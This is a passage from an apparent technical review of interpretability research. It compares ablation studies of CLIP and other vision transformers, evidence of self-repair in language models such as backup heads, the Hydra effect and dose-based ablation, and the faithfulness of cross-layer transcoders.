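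This result does not establish that "the final representation is concentrated in a few dominant terms", because the experiment doesn't compare the terms with the other 24 parts of the representation or show that the highest-scored terms are the most influential of the twelve.

Most of the missing runs would take little compute. There are 4,096 ways to keep or remove twelve terms, which makes about 20 million vectors for 5,000 images. With the trained CLTs, one GPU could probably classify them all in minutes.

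The run with no terms should come first. If h alone scored close to 80.54% on ImageNet-100, the terms would have little accuracy to account for, and the 5.6-point loss would have to come from disrupting the balance among them. If h alone scored far lower, say 60%, the recovery with four terms would be impressive.

Removing each of the twelve terms on its own would then test the ranking directly. For each image, one could check whether the highest-scored term is also the most damaging to remove, and compute the rank correlation between score and damage over all twelve. The comparison of the two token settings suggests this correlation may be modest on CIFAR-100 and COCO. Removing each of the 495 sets of four would show whether removing the top-scored four does more damage than removing other sets that contain the top term.

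The ablations should be repeated with each term replaced by its dataset mean instead of zero. If the loss on ImageNet-100 fell from 5.6 points to near zero, the top term would mostly be supplying a constant. If most of the loss remained, the term would carry information about the individual image, as the researchers' interpretation requires. A change of the same length in a shuffled direction, as in the MambaVision study by Kousar and Zia, would show how much of the damage comes from the size of the change alone.

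None of these runs would test the claim about the final representation, because h would be present in all of them. Testing it would require breaking h into its 24 terms and ranking them together with the twelve from the CLT by their projection onto the sum of all 36. Mean-ablating the top few would show whether a small set dominates and whether that set includes any part of the last MLP output.

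## Where other ablation studies locate the representation

Chatzoudis and colleagues left 24 of the 25 terms in CLIP's final representation untouched. Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) had already ablated those terms in the experiment that first applied this kind of test to CLIP. Later studies extended the test to other models, to connections between layers, and to whole layers.

### Direct effects in CLIP

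Gandelsman and colleagues used three OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-2B, a set of about two billion image-text pairs. They replaced chosen terms of the finished sum with their averages over ImageNet's validation images (mean ablation) and measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet.

They first replaced the terms of all MLP blocks at once.

| Model | Layers | Original accuracy | All MLP terms replaced | Loss (points) |
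|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 12 | 70.22% | 67.04% | 3.18 |
| ViT-L/14 | 24 | 75.25% | 74.12% | 1.13 |
| ViT-H/14 | 32 | 77.95% | 76.30% | 1.65 |

In ViT-B/16 this removes the image-specific part of 12 of the 25 terms, for a loss of about three points.

The ablation replaced the attention terms in more and more layers, starting from the first. Accuracy barely changed as long as the last four layers kept their own attention outputs, but fell sharply once those were replaced too. Four layers are a third of the attention layers in ViT-B/16 but only an eighth in ViT-H/14.

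A further experiment on ViT-L/14 comes close to a test of sufficiency. The researchers kept only the 64 attention heads of the last four layers and replaced every other term with its mean. They also projected each head's output onto 60 directions taken from text descriptions, which discards most of its 768 dimensions. The model still reached 72.77% accuracy, 97% of its original accuracy. The attention terms from these four layers would probably do at least as well without the projection. The baseline is clear, unlike in the transcoder test, because replacing every term with its mean would give all images the same representation and reduce accuracy to 0.1%.

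Compared with the 2026 experiment, this is much better evidence that a few terms dominate CLIP's final representation. But the dominant terms are attention outputs, which a cross-layer transcoder doesn't decompose. Mean ablation also leaves in place whatever is constant across images, so these results concern only the differences between images.

The content of the late attention terms comes almost entirely from patch tokens. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the part of each attention output that the class token draws from itself, accuracy fell by only about one point in each model (from 70.22% to 69.37% in ViT-B/16). Replacing the MLP terms as well gave 67.32% in ViT-B/16, slightly higher than the 67.04% from replacing the MLP terms alone, so replacing more terms doesn't always reduce accuracy further.

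They also ablated random heads as a control. On Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, mean-ablating the heads that respond to location raised ViT-L/14's accuracy on its worst group of images from 47.7% to 72.9%. Ablating ten random heads raised it to 57.7% in the best of five attempts. Much of the improvement therefore depends on which heads are ablated, but a random choice can also shift this measure by ten points. In ViT-H/14, ablating the chosen heads raised it by only six points, from 37.2% to 43.3%, and ablating the best random set didn't raise it at all.

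### Six models compared

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested whether the late concentration in CLIP also occurs in other vision transformers. Their automated decomposition made this practical because it also handles models that merge patches between layers or average over tokens at the end. An average of 49 token vectors, for example, can be decomposed because it is a sum of 49 vectors, each divided by 49. They kept one piece per attention head and one per MLP block, and counted only direct contributions.

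They then worked backwards from the last layer, replacing more and more contributions with their dataset means, and measured accuracy on ImageNet.

| Model | Training data | Training method | As late layers are replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Part of LAION-2B | Matching images to texts | Accuracy soon falls to zero |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 142 million images | Without labels | Accuracy soon falls to zero |
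| DINO ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | Without labels | Gradual decline |
| DeiT ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | Class labels | Gradual decline |
| Swin Base | ImageNet | Class labels | Gradual decline |
| MaxViT Small | ImageNet | Class labels | Gradual decline, little effect from the last four layers |

The four models trained on ImageNet reached zero only after more than half their layers were removed. A short list of late layers may therefore describe CLIP well but DeiT poorly.

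Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that training on ImageNet leads a model to store features useful for ImageNet classes redundantly across layers. Class labels can't be the whole reason, because DINO trained without them and still declined gradually. But only two models trained on other data support the explanation, and both also saw far more images. Testing all six models on a dataset none of them trained on would show whether the redundancy is specific to ImageNet classes.

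They also conclude that the first few layers of every model contribute little. Their test shows that these layers can't support the classification on their own, but it can't show that the model would do well without them, because accuracy is already zero by the time the ablation reaches them. The ablations that started at the first layer tested this for CLIP, but the other five models would need the same test.

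### How MLP blocks act through later attention

A block with a small direct effect can still matter through later blocks. Gandelsman and colleagues (2024) measured one such route, the second-order effect through later attention heads, in OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32. Leaving out layer normalisation, the effect of neuron n in layer l on an image I is

$$\phi_n^l(I) = \sum_{l'=l+1}^{L}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} p_i^{l,n}(I)\; a_i^{l',h}(I)\; P\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,w^{l,n}$$

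Here $p_i^{l,n}$ is the neuron's activation on token i, and $a_i^{l',h}$ is the weight that head h of a later layer l′ gives to that token when updating the class token. The vector $w^{l,n}$ is what the neuron writes per unit of activation. The head's matrix $W_{VO}^{l',h}$ and the projection P map this vector into the space that images and texts share.

Suppose a neuron has activation 2 on one patch token and 0 on all other tokens, including the class token. Its direct effect is zero. One later head gives that patch a weight of 0.3 and turns the neuron's vector into (1, 0), the direction of "cat". Another gives it a weight of 0.1 and turns the vector into (0, 1). The second-order effect is then

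$$2 \cdot 0.3 \cdot (1, 0) + 2 \cdot 0.1 \cdot (0, 1) = (0.6,\ 0.2)$$

In the residual sum, all of this is credited to the attention blocks.

Gandelsman and colleagues mean-ablated the second-order effects of all neurons in one layer at a time. ImageNet accuracy fell most for layers 8 to 10, apparently numbered from 0 to 11. These layers come just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects, layers 9 to 11, so the late attention blocks seem to pass on information that the preceding MLP blocks helped to compute. In a ViT-L/14, the largest drop was smaller and the effect was spread over more layers.

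For layer 9, they compared this with replacing the neurons' activations by their means and letting the rest of the model recompute.

| Ablation of all neurons in layer 9 | Do later layers recompute? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order effects only | No | 29.6% |
| Neuron activations | Yes | 52.3% |

The broader intervention did less damage, which the researchers attribute to self-repair in later layers. Both figures show that the layer matters. In the OpenCLIP models, by contrast, replacing the direct effects of every MLP block at once caused a drop of at most 3.2 points.

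Each neuron had a significant second-order effect on less than 2% of images, and replacing the effect with its mean on the rest did not change accuracy much. An importance score averaged over a dataset would be low for such a neuron, even if some predictions depended on it.

The formula leaves out any effect a neuron has on where later heads attend or on the activations of other neurons, so the second-order effect is also only part of the neuron's influence.

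The last MLP block has no second-order effects, because no attention block follows it. Chatzoudis and colleagues divided the output of this block, so the fact that MLP blocks matter through their effect on later attention doesn't support their claim about dominant terms.

### Deleting whole layers

In a residual network, one can delete a whole layer by passing its input straight to the next layer. This zero-ablates the layer's attention and MLP outputs for every token at once, and it measures their total effect.

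Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, found that vision transformers lose little accuracy when any single layer except the first is removed. The ablations of CLIP from the first layer onwards had shown almost no direct effect in the early layers. The models differ, but together the results suggest that a layer can contribute almost nothing directly to the final sum and still be important for accuracy.

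A small model can tolerate losing one layer but not several. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness* (2024) reports accuracy after removing random sets of layers, with ten sets of each size. With a third of the layers removed, ViT-B's accuracy was close to zero, while ViT-L's was still about 75%. Results from deleting one layer are therefore weak evidence of how many layers a model needs.

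*TOAST* (2024) uses a milder ablation, replacing a single layer with a trained linear map so that the model loses only what the map can't reproduce. With a newly trained classifier on top, one model's ImageNet accuracy fell by 8.26% when the map replaced layer 1, by about 2% for layers 3 to 5, and by 14.21% for layer 11. Two other models also lost the least accuracy around layers 3 and 4 and more at both ends. In another model, however, replacing layer 8 lowered accuracy by 17.62%. The late layers are important by this measure too, but the first layer is as well.

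The most recent study is Viespoli and Nanni's *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers* (2026), which looks for layers that can be deleted to speed up a model without retraining it. They score each layer by the cosine similarity between its input and output on sample images. They delete layers with scores near 1 first, because these layers hardly change the direction of the token vectors.

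Deleting 20% of DINOv2-Giant's 40 layers reduced its ImageNet accuracy by less than 1%, and deleting ten layers left it with 98.4% of its original accuracy. Deleting one layer from a 12-layer ViT-Base reduced accuracy by about seven points. That seems high compared with the 2021 finding of "little" loss, but the studies used different checkpoints, and "little" can cover a wide range.

The DINOv2 result can be reconciled with the six-model comparison, in which a smaller DINOv2 lost all its accuracy when a few late contributions were replaced. A model can depend on its last few layers but not on many of the others, and a 40-layer model can have more of these dispensable layers than a 12-layer one. Deletion also allows the remaining layers' outputs to adapt, while an edit to the finished sum does not.

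Viespoli and Nanni also removed attention and MLP blocks separately in their 2026 study. Bhojanapalli and colleagues had found that removing attention hurt more than removing MLP blocks, but Viespoli and Nanni found that which removal hurt more depended on the model. In DINOv2, removing whole layers did less harm than removing only one type of block. Perhaps the two blocks in a layer partly balance each other, so that removing one leaves the other's output uncorrected. The pruning experiments don't test this explanation.

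### Keeping a small set of connections

Żukowska and colleagues (2026) asked which connections between components a model needs to recognise one class. Their method, Vi-CD, starts with the full model and 128 correctly classified images of the class. It tests one connection at a time by replacing its signal with the one from the edited image, where the object is missing. If this changes the class's logit by less than a threshold, the connection stays replaced for the rest of the search. Later components recompute after each replacement. The connections that have not been replaced by the end form the circuit for that class.

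In a ViT-B trained on ImageNet, circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections had near-perfect accuracy on their own class. The strongest competing method, which estimates each connection's importance from gradients, needed about ten times as many connections for comparable accuracy. For OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, the researchers plot a similar advantage but give no percentages in the text. They set the thresholds so that circuits would keep more than 80% of the original performance, so the retained accuracy is partly a design choice. The small number of connections needed is more informative.

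Unlike scoring layers, this method also scores connections between components inside the model. By the researchers' rules, a model with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer has 2,041 connections, so 10% is about 200. Only 157 of the 2,041 lead directly to the output: one from the input, 144 from attention heads and 12 from MLP blocks. These correspond to the terms of the final sum, with attention split by head. The other 1,884 link components inside the model, and scores for the final sum don't cover them.

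A circuit also doesn't rank layers. Vi-CD may keep an MLP block's connection to one later head and replace its connections to all the others, so calling the whole block important or unimportant makes little sense.

The accuracy figures use only images of the circuit's own class, so a circuit that predicted that class for every image would score 100%. Żukowska and colleagues partly address this weakness by merging the circuits of two classes and testing whether the merged circuit can tell them apart. Testing each single circuit on images of other classes would be more direct.

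The circuits are also not unique. When the researchers repeated the search for a class with different images, two circuits typically shared 60% to 80% of all the connections that appeared in either. Using more images made the results more consistent. They interpret the variation as redundancy, meaning that several overlapping sets of connections can do the same job. If they are right, the model may still use a connection that is missing from one circuit.

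A second experiment gives evidence that early layers matter in CLIP. Writing the name of another class on a photograph often makes CLIP choose that class. The researchers found circuits for this error and weakened the signals in those circuits that distinguish images with text from images without it. For large text, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 57.0% to 55.8%. Restricting the change to early layers still prevented many attacks. Making the same change to an equal number of random connections was much less effective. So early layers carry information that can decide CLIP's prediction, although they directly add very little to the final sum.

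### What each ablation changed

The studies differ mainly in whether later layers recompute after the change.

| Study | What it divided or removed | Replacement | Do later layers recompute? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) | Terms of CLIP's final representation | Dataset mean | No | The last four attention layers matter most, MLP blocks little |
| Balasubramanian and colleagues | Terms of the final representation in six models | Dataset mean | No | Late concentration in CLIP and DINOv2, gradual decline in the others |
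| Gandelsman and colleagues (2024) | Effects of CLIP's MLP neurons through later attention | Dataset mean | No | Layers 8 to 10 matter most in ViT-B/32 |
| Bhojanapalli and colleagues | Single layers | Nothing | Yes | Most can go, but not the first |
| *TOAST* | Single layers | Linear map | Yes | Mostly largest losses at the first and late layers |
| Viespoli and Nanni | Layers, or single attention and MLP blocks | Nothing | Yes | DINOv2-Giant can lose a fifth of its layers |
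| Żukowska and colleagues | Connections between components | Signals from edited images | Yes | Under 10% of connections suffice for a class in ViT-B |

Tests without recomputation mostly point to late layers, since those write the image-specific part of the final sum. In tests with recomputation, early layers also appear important because later layers depend on them. Neither result corrects the other. Only the first three rows use dataset means, so part of the difference between the two groups could also come from the choice of replacement value.

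### Newer and larger encoders

As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a repeat of the CLIP direct-effect ablations on newer image encoders such as DINOv3. Viespoli and Nanni include DINOv3 in their study, but they delete its layers, which does not isolate direct effects.

The closest follow-up on a larger CLIP model is *Decoding Vision Transformers* (Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues, 2025). They studied the 48-layer ViT-bigG/14 and turned the direct contributions of single attention heads into pictures. They ran the model on an image and on random noise, multiplied the difference between a head's two outputs by 100, and added it to the noise run, holding all later blocks at their values for noise. A diffusion model then generated a picture from the resulting representation.

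Some heads well before the last four layers produced recognisable pictures, including one in layer 36 of a model whose last layer is 47. This could mean direct contributions begin earlier in larger models, but the evidence is limited. The researchers used only eight ImageNet photographs, and multiplying a contribution by 100 makes its content visible without showing whether it was large enough to matter.

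Takatsuki and colleagues therefore also ablated the heads and measured how far CLIP's final representation moved. Heads whose pictures resembled the input tended to have larger effects. But some of these heads had little effect, even though their direct contributions clearly described the image. The researchers suspect that later layers made up for the loss.

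## When later layers compensate for a removed one

Researchers call it self-repair when later components compensate for the loss of an earlier one, as Takatsuki and colleagues suspected in CLIP. Nearly all the evidence for self-repair comes from language models.

### The arithmetic of self-repair

Suppose an attention head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token. If later components didn't react, removing the head would lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, write this as

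$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}} = -0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$$

where Δlogit is the total effect of the removal and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Self-repair is therefore the indirect effect in a case where it offsets the direct one. If the logit had fallen by 0.8, the indirect effect would have been −0.3. Rushing and Nanda call that downstream breakage, because later components do worse without the head.

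Two different mechanisms can produce the same amount of self-repair. In both rows of this invented example, the first component adds 1 to the logit and a later component reacts to it.

| Case | Before removal | After removal of the first component | Fall in logit | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Backup | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 0.7 = 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

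In the erasure case, the later component normally cancels most of what the first one writes, so it has nothing to cancel once the first is removed. The formula gives 0.7, the same as when a backup replaces the removed component, even though no other component has taken over its function.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that each required a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at the last token with its value on other prompts, let the later layers recompute, and measured the change in the logit of the model's original top answer. They compared this change, the total effect, with the layer's direct effect, which they calculated with the final normalisation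 held fixed.

If removing a layer also deprives later layers of input they need, the total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect. But for most prompts and layers, the direct effect was larger, and the two measures were poorly correlated except in the late layers.

McGrath and colleagues remeasured the direct effects of all later layers after each ablation. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 substantially increased the contribution of attention layer 20, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. Many later MLP layers had been lowering the logit of the top answer, and after the ablation they lowered it less.

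Direct effect predicted compensation best at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit between the two explained 92% of the variance. That figure measures how predictable the compensation was, not how much of the loss was restored. Compensation was strongest for the middle layers, where later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Ablating a middle layer with a direct effect of 1 would therefore show an effect of about 0.3.

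When layer 23 was ablated, almost all the compensation came from MLP layers erasing less. Increased contributions from other attention layers, which gave the effect its name, played a larger part when an earlier layer was ablated.

The first layers had large total effects but almost no direct effects. Very late layers had only direct effects, since few layers came after them to respond to the ablation.

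Researchers first found self-repair in GPT-2-small and suspected that it came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. But Chinchilla also shows self-repair and was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components and so reward robustness.

### Normalisation, erasure neurons and noise

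McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers of one model on one type of prompt. Rushing and Nanda removed single heads from models of several families and sizes, using ordinary text. For Pythia-1B, they used a million tokens. Because a head has a large direct effect on only a few tokens, they focused on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was highest. Later components compensated for the removal of many heads in the later layers, but on average only partly.

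Some of this repair involves no later attention or MLP block. The final normalisation divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to its length. If a head's output points roughly the same way as the rest of the stream, removing it shortens the stream, so the new factor S′ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

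If the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% change in scale makes up 0.19 of the lost 0.5.

For one head in Pythia-160M, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. The model's attention and MLP blocks run in parallel, so only normalisation could respond to the removal of another head, in the last layer. Zero-ablating that head sometimes raised the correct logit even when the head's direct effect was positive.

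Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers. This figure is rough because they capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100 after finding some extreme values. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair instead of the direct effect.

Erasure can also be traced to individual neurons. In Llama-7B, the neuron that responded most to the removal of one head restored at least 10% of that head's direct effect in over 40% of the selected cases, although the layer has 11,008 neurons. These neurons usually suppressed the correct token before the ablation and suppressed it less afterwards. Different neurons responded on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest responders on more than 16% of tokens.

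The amount restored also varied widely between tokens, which the averages do not show. When the same head was removed, later components might restore almost none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another. For some heads, the direct effect did not predict the effect of removal. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism.

One possible reason later layers compensate for a removed one is the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that many components reduce the remaining error in the model's current prediction. A later component has little to add if an earlier one has already done a task, but can do the task itself if the earlier one is missing. This would produce backups without any dedicated repair system. However, in informal observations, some basic types of attention head didn't seem to have backups, so the hypothesis may describe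 only part of a model.

### Finding the backup heads

The best-known example of heads compensating for removed ones is in GPT-2-small. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", three "name-mover" heads help the model predict "Mary". Removing all three reduces the logit difference between the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29.

According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), two heads that normally push against the predicted name account for 39% of the self-repair after this removal. The model also has eight known backup heads, whose combined direct contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68, as measured in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. That paper introduces a method for finding such heads:

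1. Remove each candidate head alone and measure how much the output changes.
2. Remove the known primary heads together and take the resulting output as a new reference.
3. With the primary heads still missing, remove each candidate as well and measure the change from the new reference.
4. Rank the candidates by how much their effect grew between steps 1 and 3.

The method measures the size of a change as the variance of the changes across all logits, weighted by the original probabilities and averaged over prompts. It therefore doesn't require the right answer, but it does require a list of primary heads. An invented example shows why the method compares two states of the model.

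| Candidate | Effect with primary heads | Effect without primary heads | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant backup | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Head that always matters | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Irrelevant head | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ablating heads one at a time in the intact model can't distinguish the backup head from the irrelevant one. Ranking heads only by their effects after the primary heads are removed would put the head that always matters first. The backup head ranks first only when heads are ranked by how much their effects grow once the primary heads are removed.

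The paper scores each ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head of another kind. A random ranking would score 0.5. GPT-2-small has 8 known backups among the 141 candidate heads, which gives 1,064 pairs of a backup and another kind of head.

| Ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Effect after removing the primary heads | 0.758 |
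| Growth between the two | 0.941 |
| Growth, with normalisation frozen | 0.983 |

Removing the primary heads accounts for less than half of the improvement from 0.60 to 0.94. The rest comes from subtracting the importance that heads had before the removal. Freezing normalisation helps because rescaling otherwise makes many unrelated heads seem more important after it.

With so few backup heads, several heads that are not backups can rank near the top of the list even when the AUC is 0.94. Average precision, which depends more on the top of the ranking, was 0.557.

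Two controls support the method. The researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for sets that matched the primary heads in depth and in the damage their removal caused. Using each of the 16 best matches in place of the primary heads gave an average AUC of only 0.40. The researchers then removed the real primary heads while holding the eight highest-ranked candidates at their original outputs, so that the candidates couldn't compensate. This lowered the preference for the right name by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads, although the random result varied widely.

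The evidence for other mechanisms is weaker. Across twelve tests of four mechanisms, the rank correlation between a head's growth and the repair it provided averaged 0.12, so growth would be a poor basis for identifying the backup heads in a less familiar circuit.

### Ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the later components that compensate for an ablated one already work against its signal in the intact model, and that ablation only releases this opposition. They dispute that later components switch on when an earlier one fails.

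One experiment tested four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on pairs of statements that differ in a single fact, so that one is true and the other false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons strongly affected the verdict. Replacing these neurons' values with those they take on the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right verdict.

The activation of a core neuron can be set to any value v, and Ahmad and colleagues convert that value into a dose:

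$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Here m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ is the partner's activation minus the neuron's own. The dose is 1 in the intact model, 0 at the midpoint and −1 when the neuron takes its partner's value. The table applies the formula to two invented pairs, both with a midpoint of 3.

| Value given to the neuron | Dose if the activations are 5 and 1 | Dose if the activations are 3.5 and 2.5 |
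|---|---|---|
| Its own | 1 | 1 |
| Midpoint, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Partner's | −1 | −1 |
| Dataset mean, 3.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Zero | −1.5 | −6 |

A dose of 0 removes the neuron's evidence about the verdict, while a negative dose inserts evidence for the wrong verdict. Li and Janson draw a similar distinction between deletion and spoofing. Zero ablation can insert contrary evidence, and in the second pair it inserts six times as much as the partner statement would. Its dose can also differ for every input.

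Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much a later direction r contributes to the right verdict at each dose. A direction can be an MLP neuron or a small part of an attention head's output. They replaced its value with the one it takes on the partner statement, with the core neurons set at the same strength in the opposite direction, and recorded how far the preference for the right verdict fell. Between doses of −1 and 1, they found an approximately straight line:

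$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

The intercept is the contribution that doesn't depend on the core neurons, and the slope γ shows how the direction responds to them. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay.

For example, one neuron in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B contributes −2.1 in the intact model, summed over the true and false statements, so it opposes the right verdict. At a dose of −1, its contribution is +1.1. A straight line between these points gives −0.5 at a dose of 0, which corresponds to deleting the core signal. The deletion would therefore reduce the neuron's opposition by 1.6, and this would count as self-repair even though the neuron would still oppose the right verdict.

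Of the 81 later directions tested, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at 0.5 and −0.5 with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. This is good evidence of a smooth response, but Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that other smooth curves might predict the intermediate results equally well. They also found that slopes tended to be steeper when what the core neuron writes more strongly matched what the later direction reads.

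The study covers one task and one position in the text. The response levels off beyond a dose of −1, and zero ablation can easily exceed that range. The study includes only directions whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth or falsity, so 52 to 16 is not an estimate of how common counterweights are in general.

### Released opposition or backup?

The dose account fits the earlier findings on erasure well. The late MLP layers in Chinchilla, the erasure neurons found by Rushing and Nanda, and the two opposing heads in GPT-2-small all suppressed the answer before ablation and suppressed it less afterwards.

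It is less clear that the account rules out backups. Ahmad and colleagues also tested the name-prediction circuit in GPT-2-small, where seven of the ten heads they could reach followed the linear law, all with negative slopes. But a negative slope means only that a component contributes more as the core signal weakens. A component that contributes 0.6 in the intact model and 1.4 at a dose of −1 is a counterweight by this definition, although it favours the right answer throughout. The combined direct contributions of the eight known backups show this kind of pattern, so "opposition" is a misleading word for such heads.

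In both accounts, the response is gradual. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the backups contributed more as the researchers removed more of the primary heads, which fits a gradual increase better than sudden activation. "Dormant backup" is therefore also an idealisation, at least for this circuit.

Uncontrolled doses are a plausible reason self-repair looked so noisy. If the same ablation removes a little evidence from one prompt and inserts a lot of contrary evidence into another, later components should respond by different amounts. But Ahmad and colleagues didn't show that controlling the dose removes the noise Rushing and Nanda found in ordinary text. Most ordinary text has no matched partner from which to calculate a dose.

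The studies also give different estimates of how much normalisation explains, but both could be right because they measured different things. Rushing and Nanda's earlier estimate of around 30% was based on how rescaling amplifies the whole logit. Ahmad and colleagues measured how rescaling changes the contribution of one later direction, which is usually much smaller, and found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the changes they checked.

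### Compensation in vision transformers

When an ablation edits CLIP's final sum, no later block can compensate because all the blocks have already run. This applies to the mean ablations by Gandelsman and colleagues and to the removal of transcoder terms from the last MLP output. Backup heads therefore can't explain why removing a term had little effect in those experiments.

Normalisation can still mask the loss of a block's contribution. In the two-layer toy model introduced at the start, the first attention block contributes 0.2 to the final vector's similarity of 0.8 with "cat". Removing its term from the finished sum changes the vector from (4, 3) to (3, 2), and the similarity rises to 0.83. By Rushing and Nanda's formula, self-repair is 0.23, more than the block's direct contribution, even though no block recomputed anything.

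Deleting a layer or replacing its output inside the network lets later blocks respond, so the measured effect may understate what the layer normally contributes. As of October 2026, no published study seems to have directly tested this compensation, called self-repair, in a vision transformer by comparing each component's direct and total effects and tracing the difference to later blocks.

The evidence for this compensation, called self-repair, is indirect. Ablating neurons in CLIP's layer 9 did less damage when later layers recomputed their outputs than when only the neurons' second-order effects were removed. Self-repair could explain the difference, but so could the comparison itself, because removing only the second-order effects combines an edited contribution with other outputs that the model computed from unedited inputs.

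Takatsuki and colleagues also didn't test their suspicion, because they didn't measure whether later heads changed. Some of the heads with weak effects may simply have contributed very little.

In *Beyond Head Importance*, Yang, Liu and Nie (2026) ranked each attention head in V-JEPA, a video transformer, by the average loss when they ablated random sets of heads that included it. Switching off the MLP in the same block substantially changed the ranks of some heads, so a head's importance depended partly on the MLP that processed its output. They also removed the more important half of all heads and retrained only the MLPs, which recovered part of the lost performance. This shows that the MLPs can learn to use the remaining heads better, but it differs from self-repair, which occurs without retraining.

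A small loss after ablation does not by itself establish self-repair. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), ablating the five heads that most clearly help GPT-2-large continue repeated sequences removed only 3.6% of the benefit the model gets from repetition. The paper describes this as compensation, but it places 184 of the model's 720 heads in the relevant group, so the five may have contributed only a small part of the benefit to begin with. Deleting a single layer from a vision transformer also usually reduces accuracy only slightly. Later layers may compensate, or the deleted layer may have added little that other layers did not already supply.

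A direct test would take little compute. Each attention head in a 12-layer CLIP model already has an exact direct contribution to the residual sum, so one could mean-ablate each head, let the later layers recompute, and record how every later term changes. Any difference that those changes don't account for would come from normalisation. The conditional method would also be practical, because ViT-B/32 has 144 heads, the same number as GPT-2-small, where the full scan with 48 prompts took under six seconds on one GPU.

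Testing the dose account in vision would require matched images. Pairs of photographs with the main object present and erased, like those Żukowska and colleagues used, could supply the two activations that define a dose. Intermediate doses would then show whether later blocks respond gradually in vision as well, and whether they were already counteracting the signal before it was removed.

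## Whether a cross-layer transcoder credits the right layers

Ablating part of CLIP shows how CLIP itself responds, though the result can be hard to interpret if later layers compensate. Removing a source layer's term from a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) changes only the transcoder's prediction. How this change relates to CLIP depends on whether the transcoder computes its predictions the way CLIP does. Training doesn't require that, because it only rewards matching CLIP's outputs with a limited number of active features.

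### Matching outputs with a different computation

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows the problem in a model that takes the absolute value of each entry of a vector. Two ReLU neurons per entry are enough:

$$|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

On random sparse vectors, a transcoder learned almost exactly these features. Olah then made 5% of the training data a single vector, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder learned an extra feature that responds to p and outputs p, although the model processes p like any other vector. The sparsity penalty favors this feature because it represents p with one active feature instead of three.

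Suppose the transcoder's only active feature near p is f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which it adds to each of the first three outputs. At p, f is 1 and the output is correct. If x₁ falls to 0.9, the model outputs (0.9, 1, 1) but the transcoder outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The two match on the training example, but their corresponding outputs depend on different inputs.

The Jacobian, the matrix of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, captures this difference. Olah penalized the gap between the two Jacobians, estimated with random vectors to save compute, and the extra feature disappeared. He calls the note preliminary and asks readers to put low confidence in it. He also doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, where neurons that serve several features at once blur the Jacobian.

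According to Olah, one reason a transcoder can't stray too far from the model is that it has to match the model again after every nonlinear step. A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom because its first-layer features can directly predict the last MLP's output, which a 12-layer model computes only after eleven more layers.

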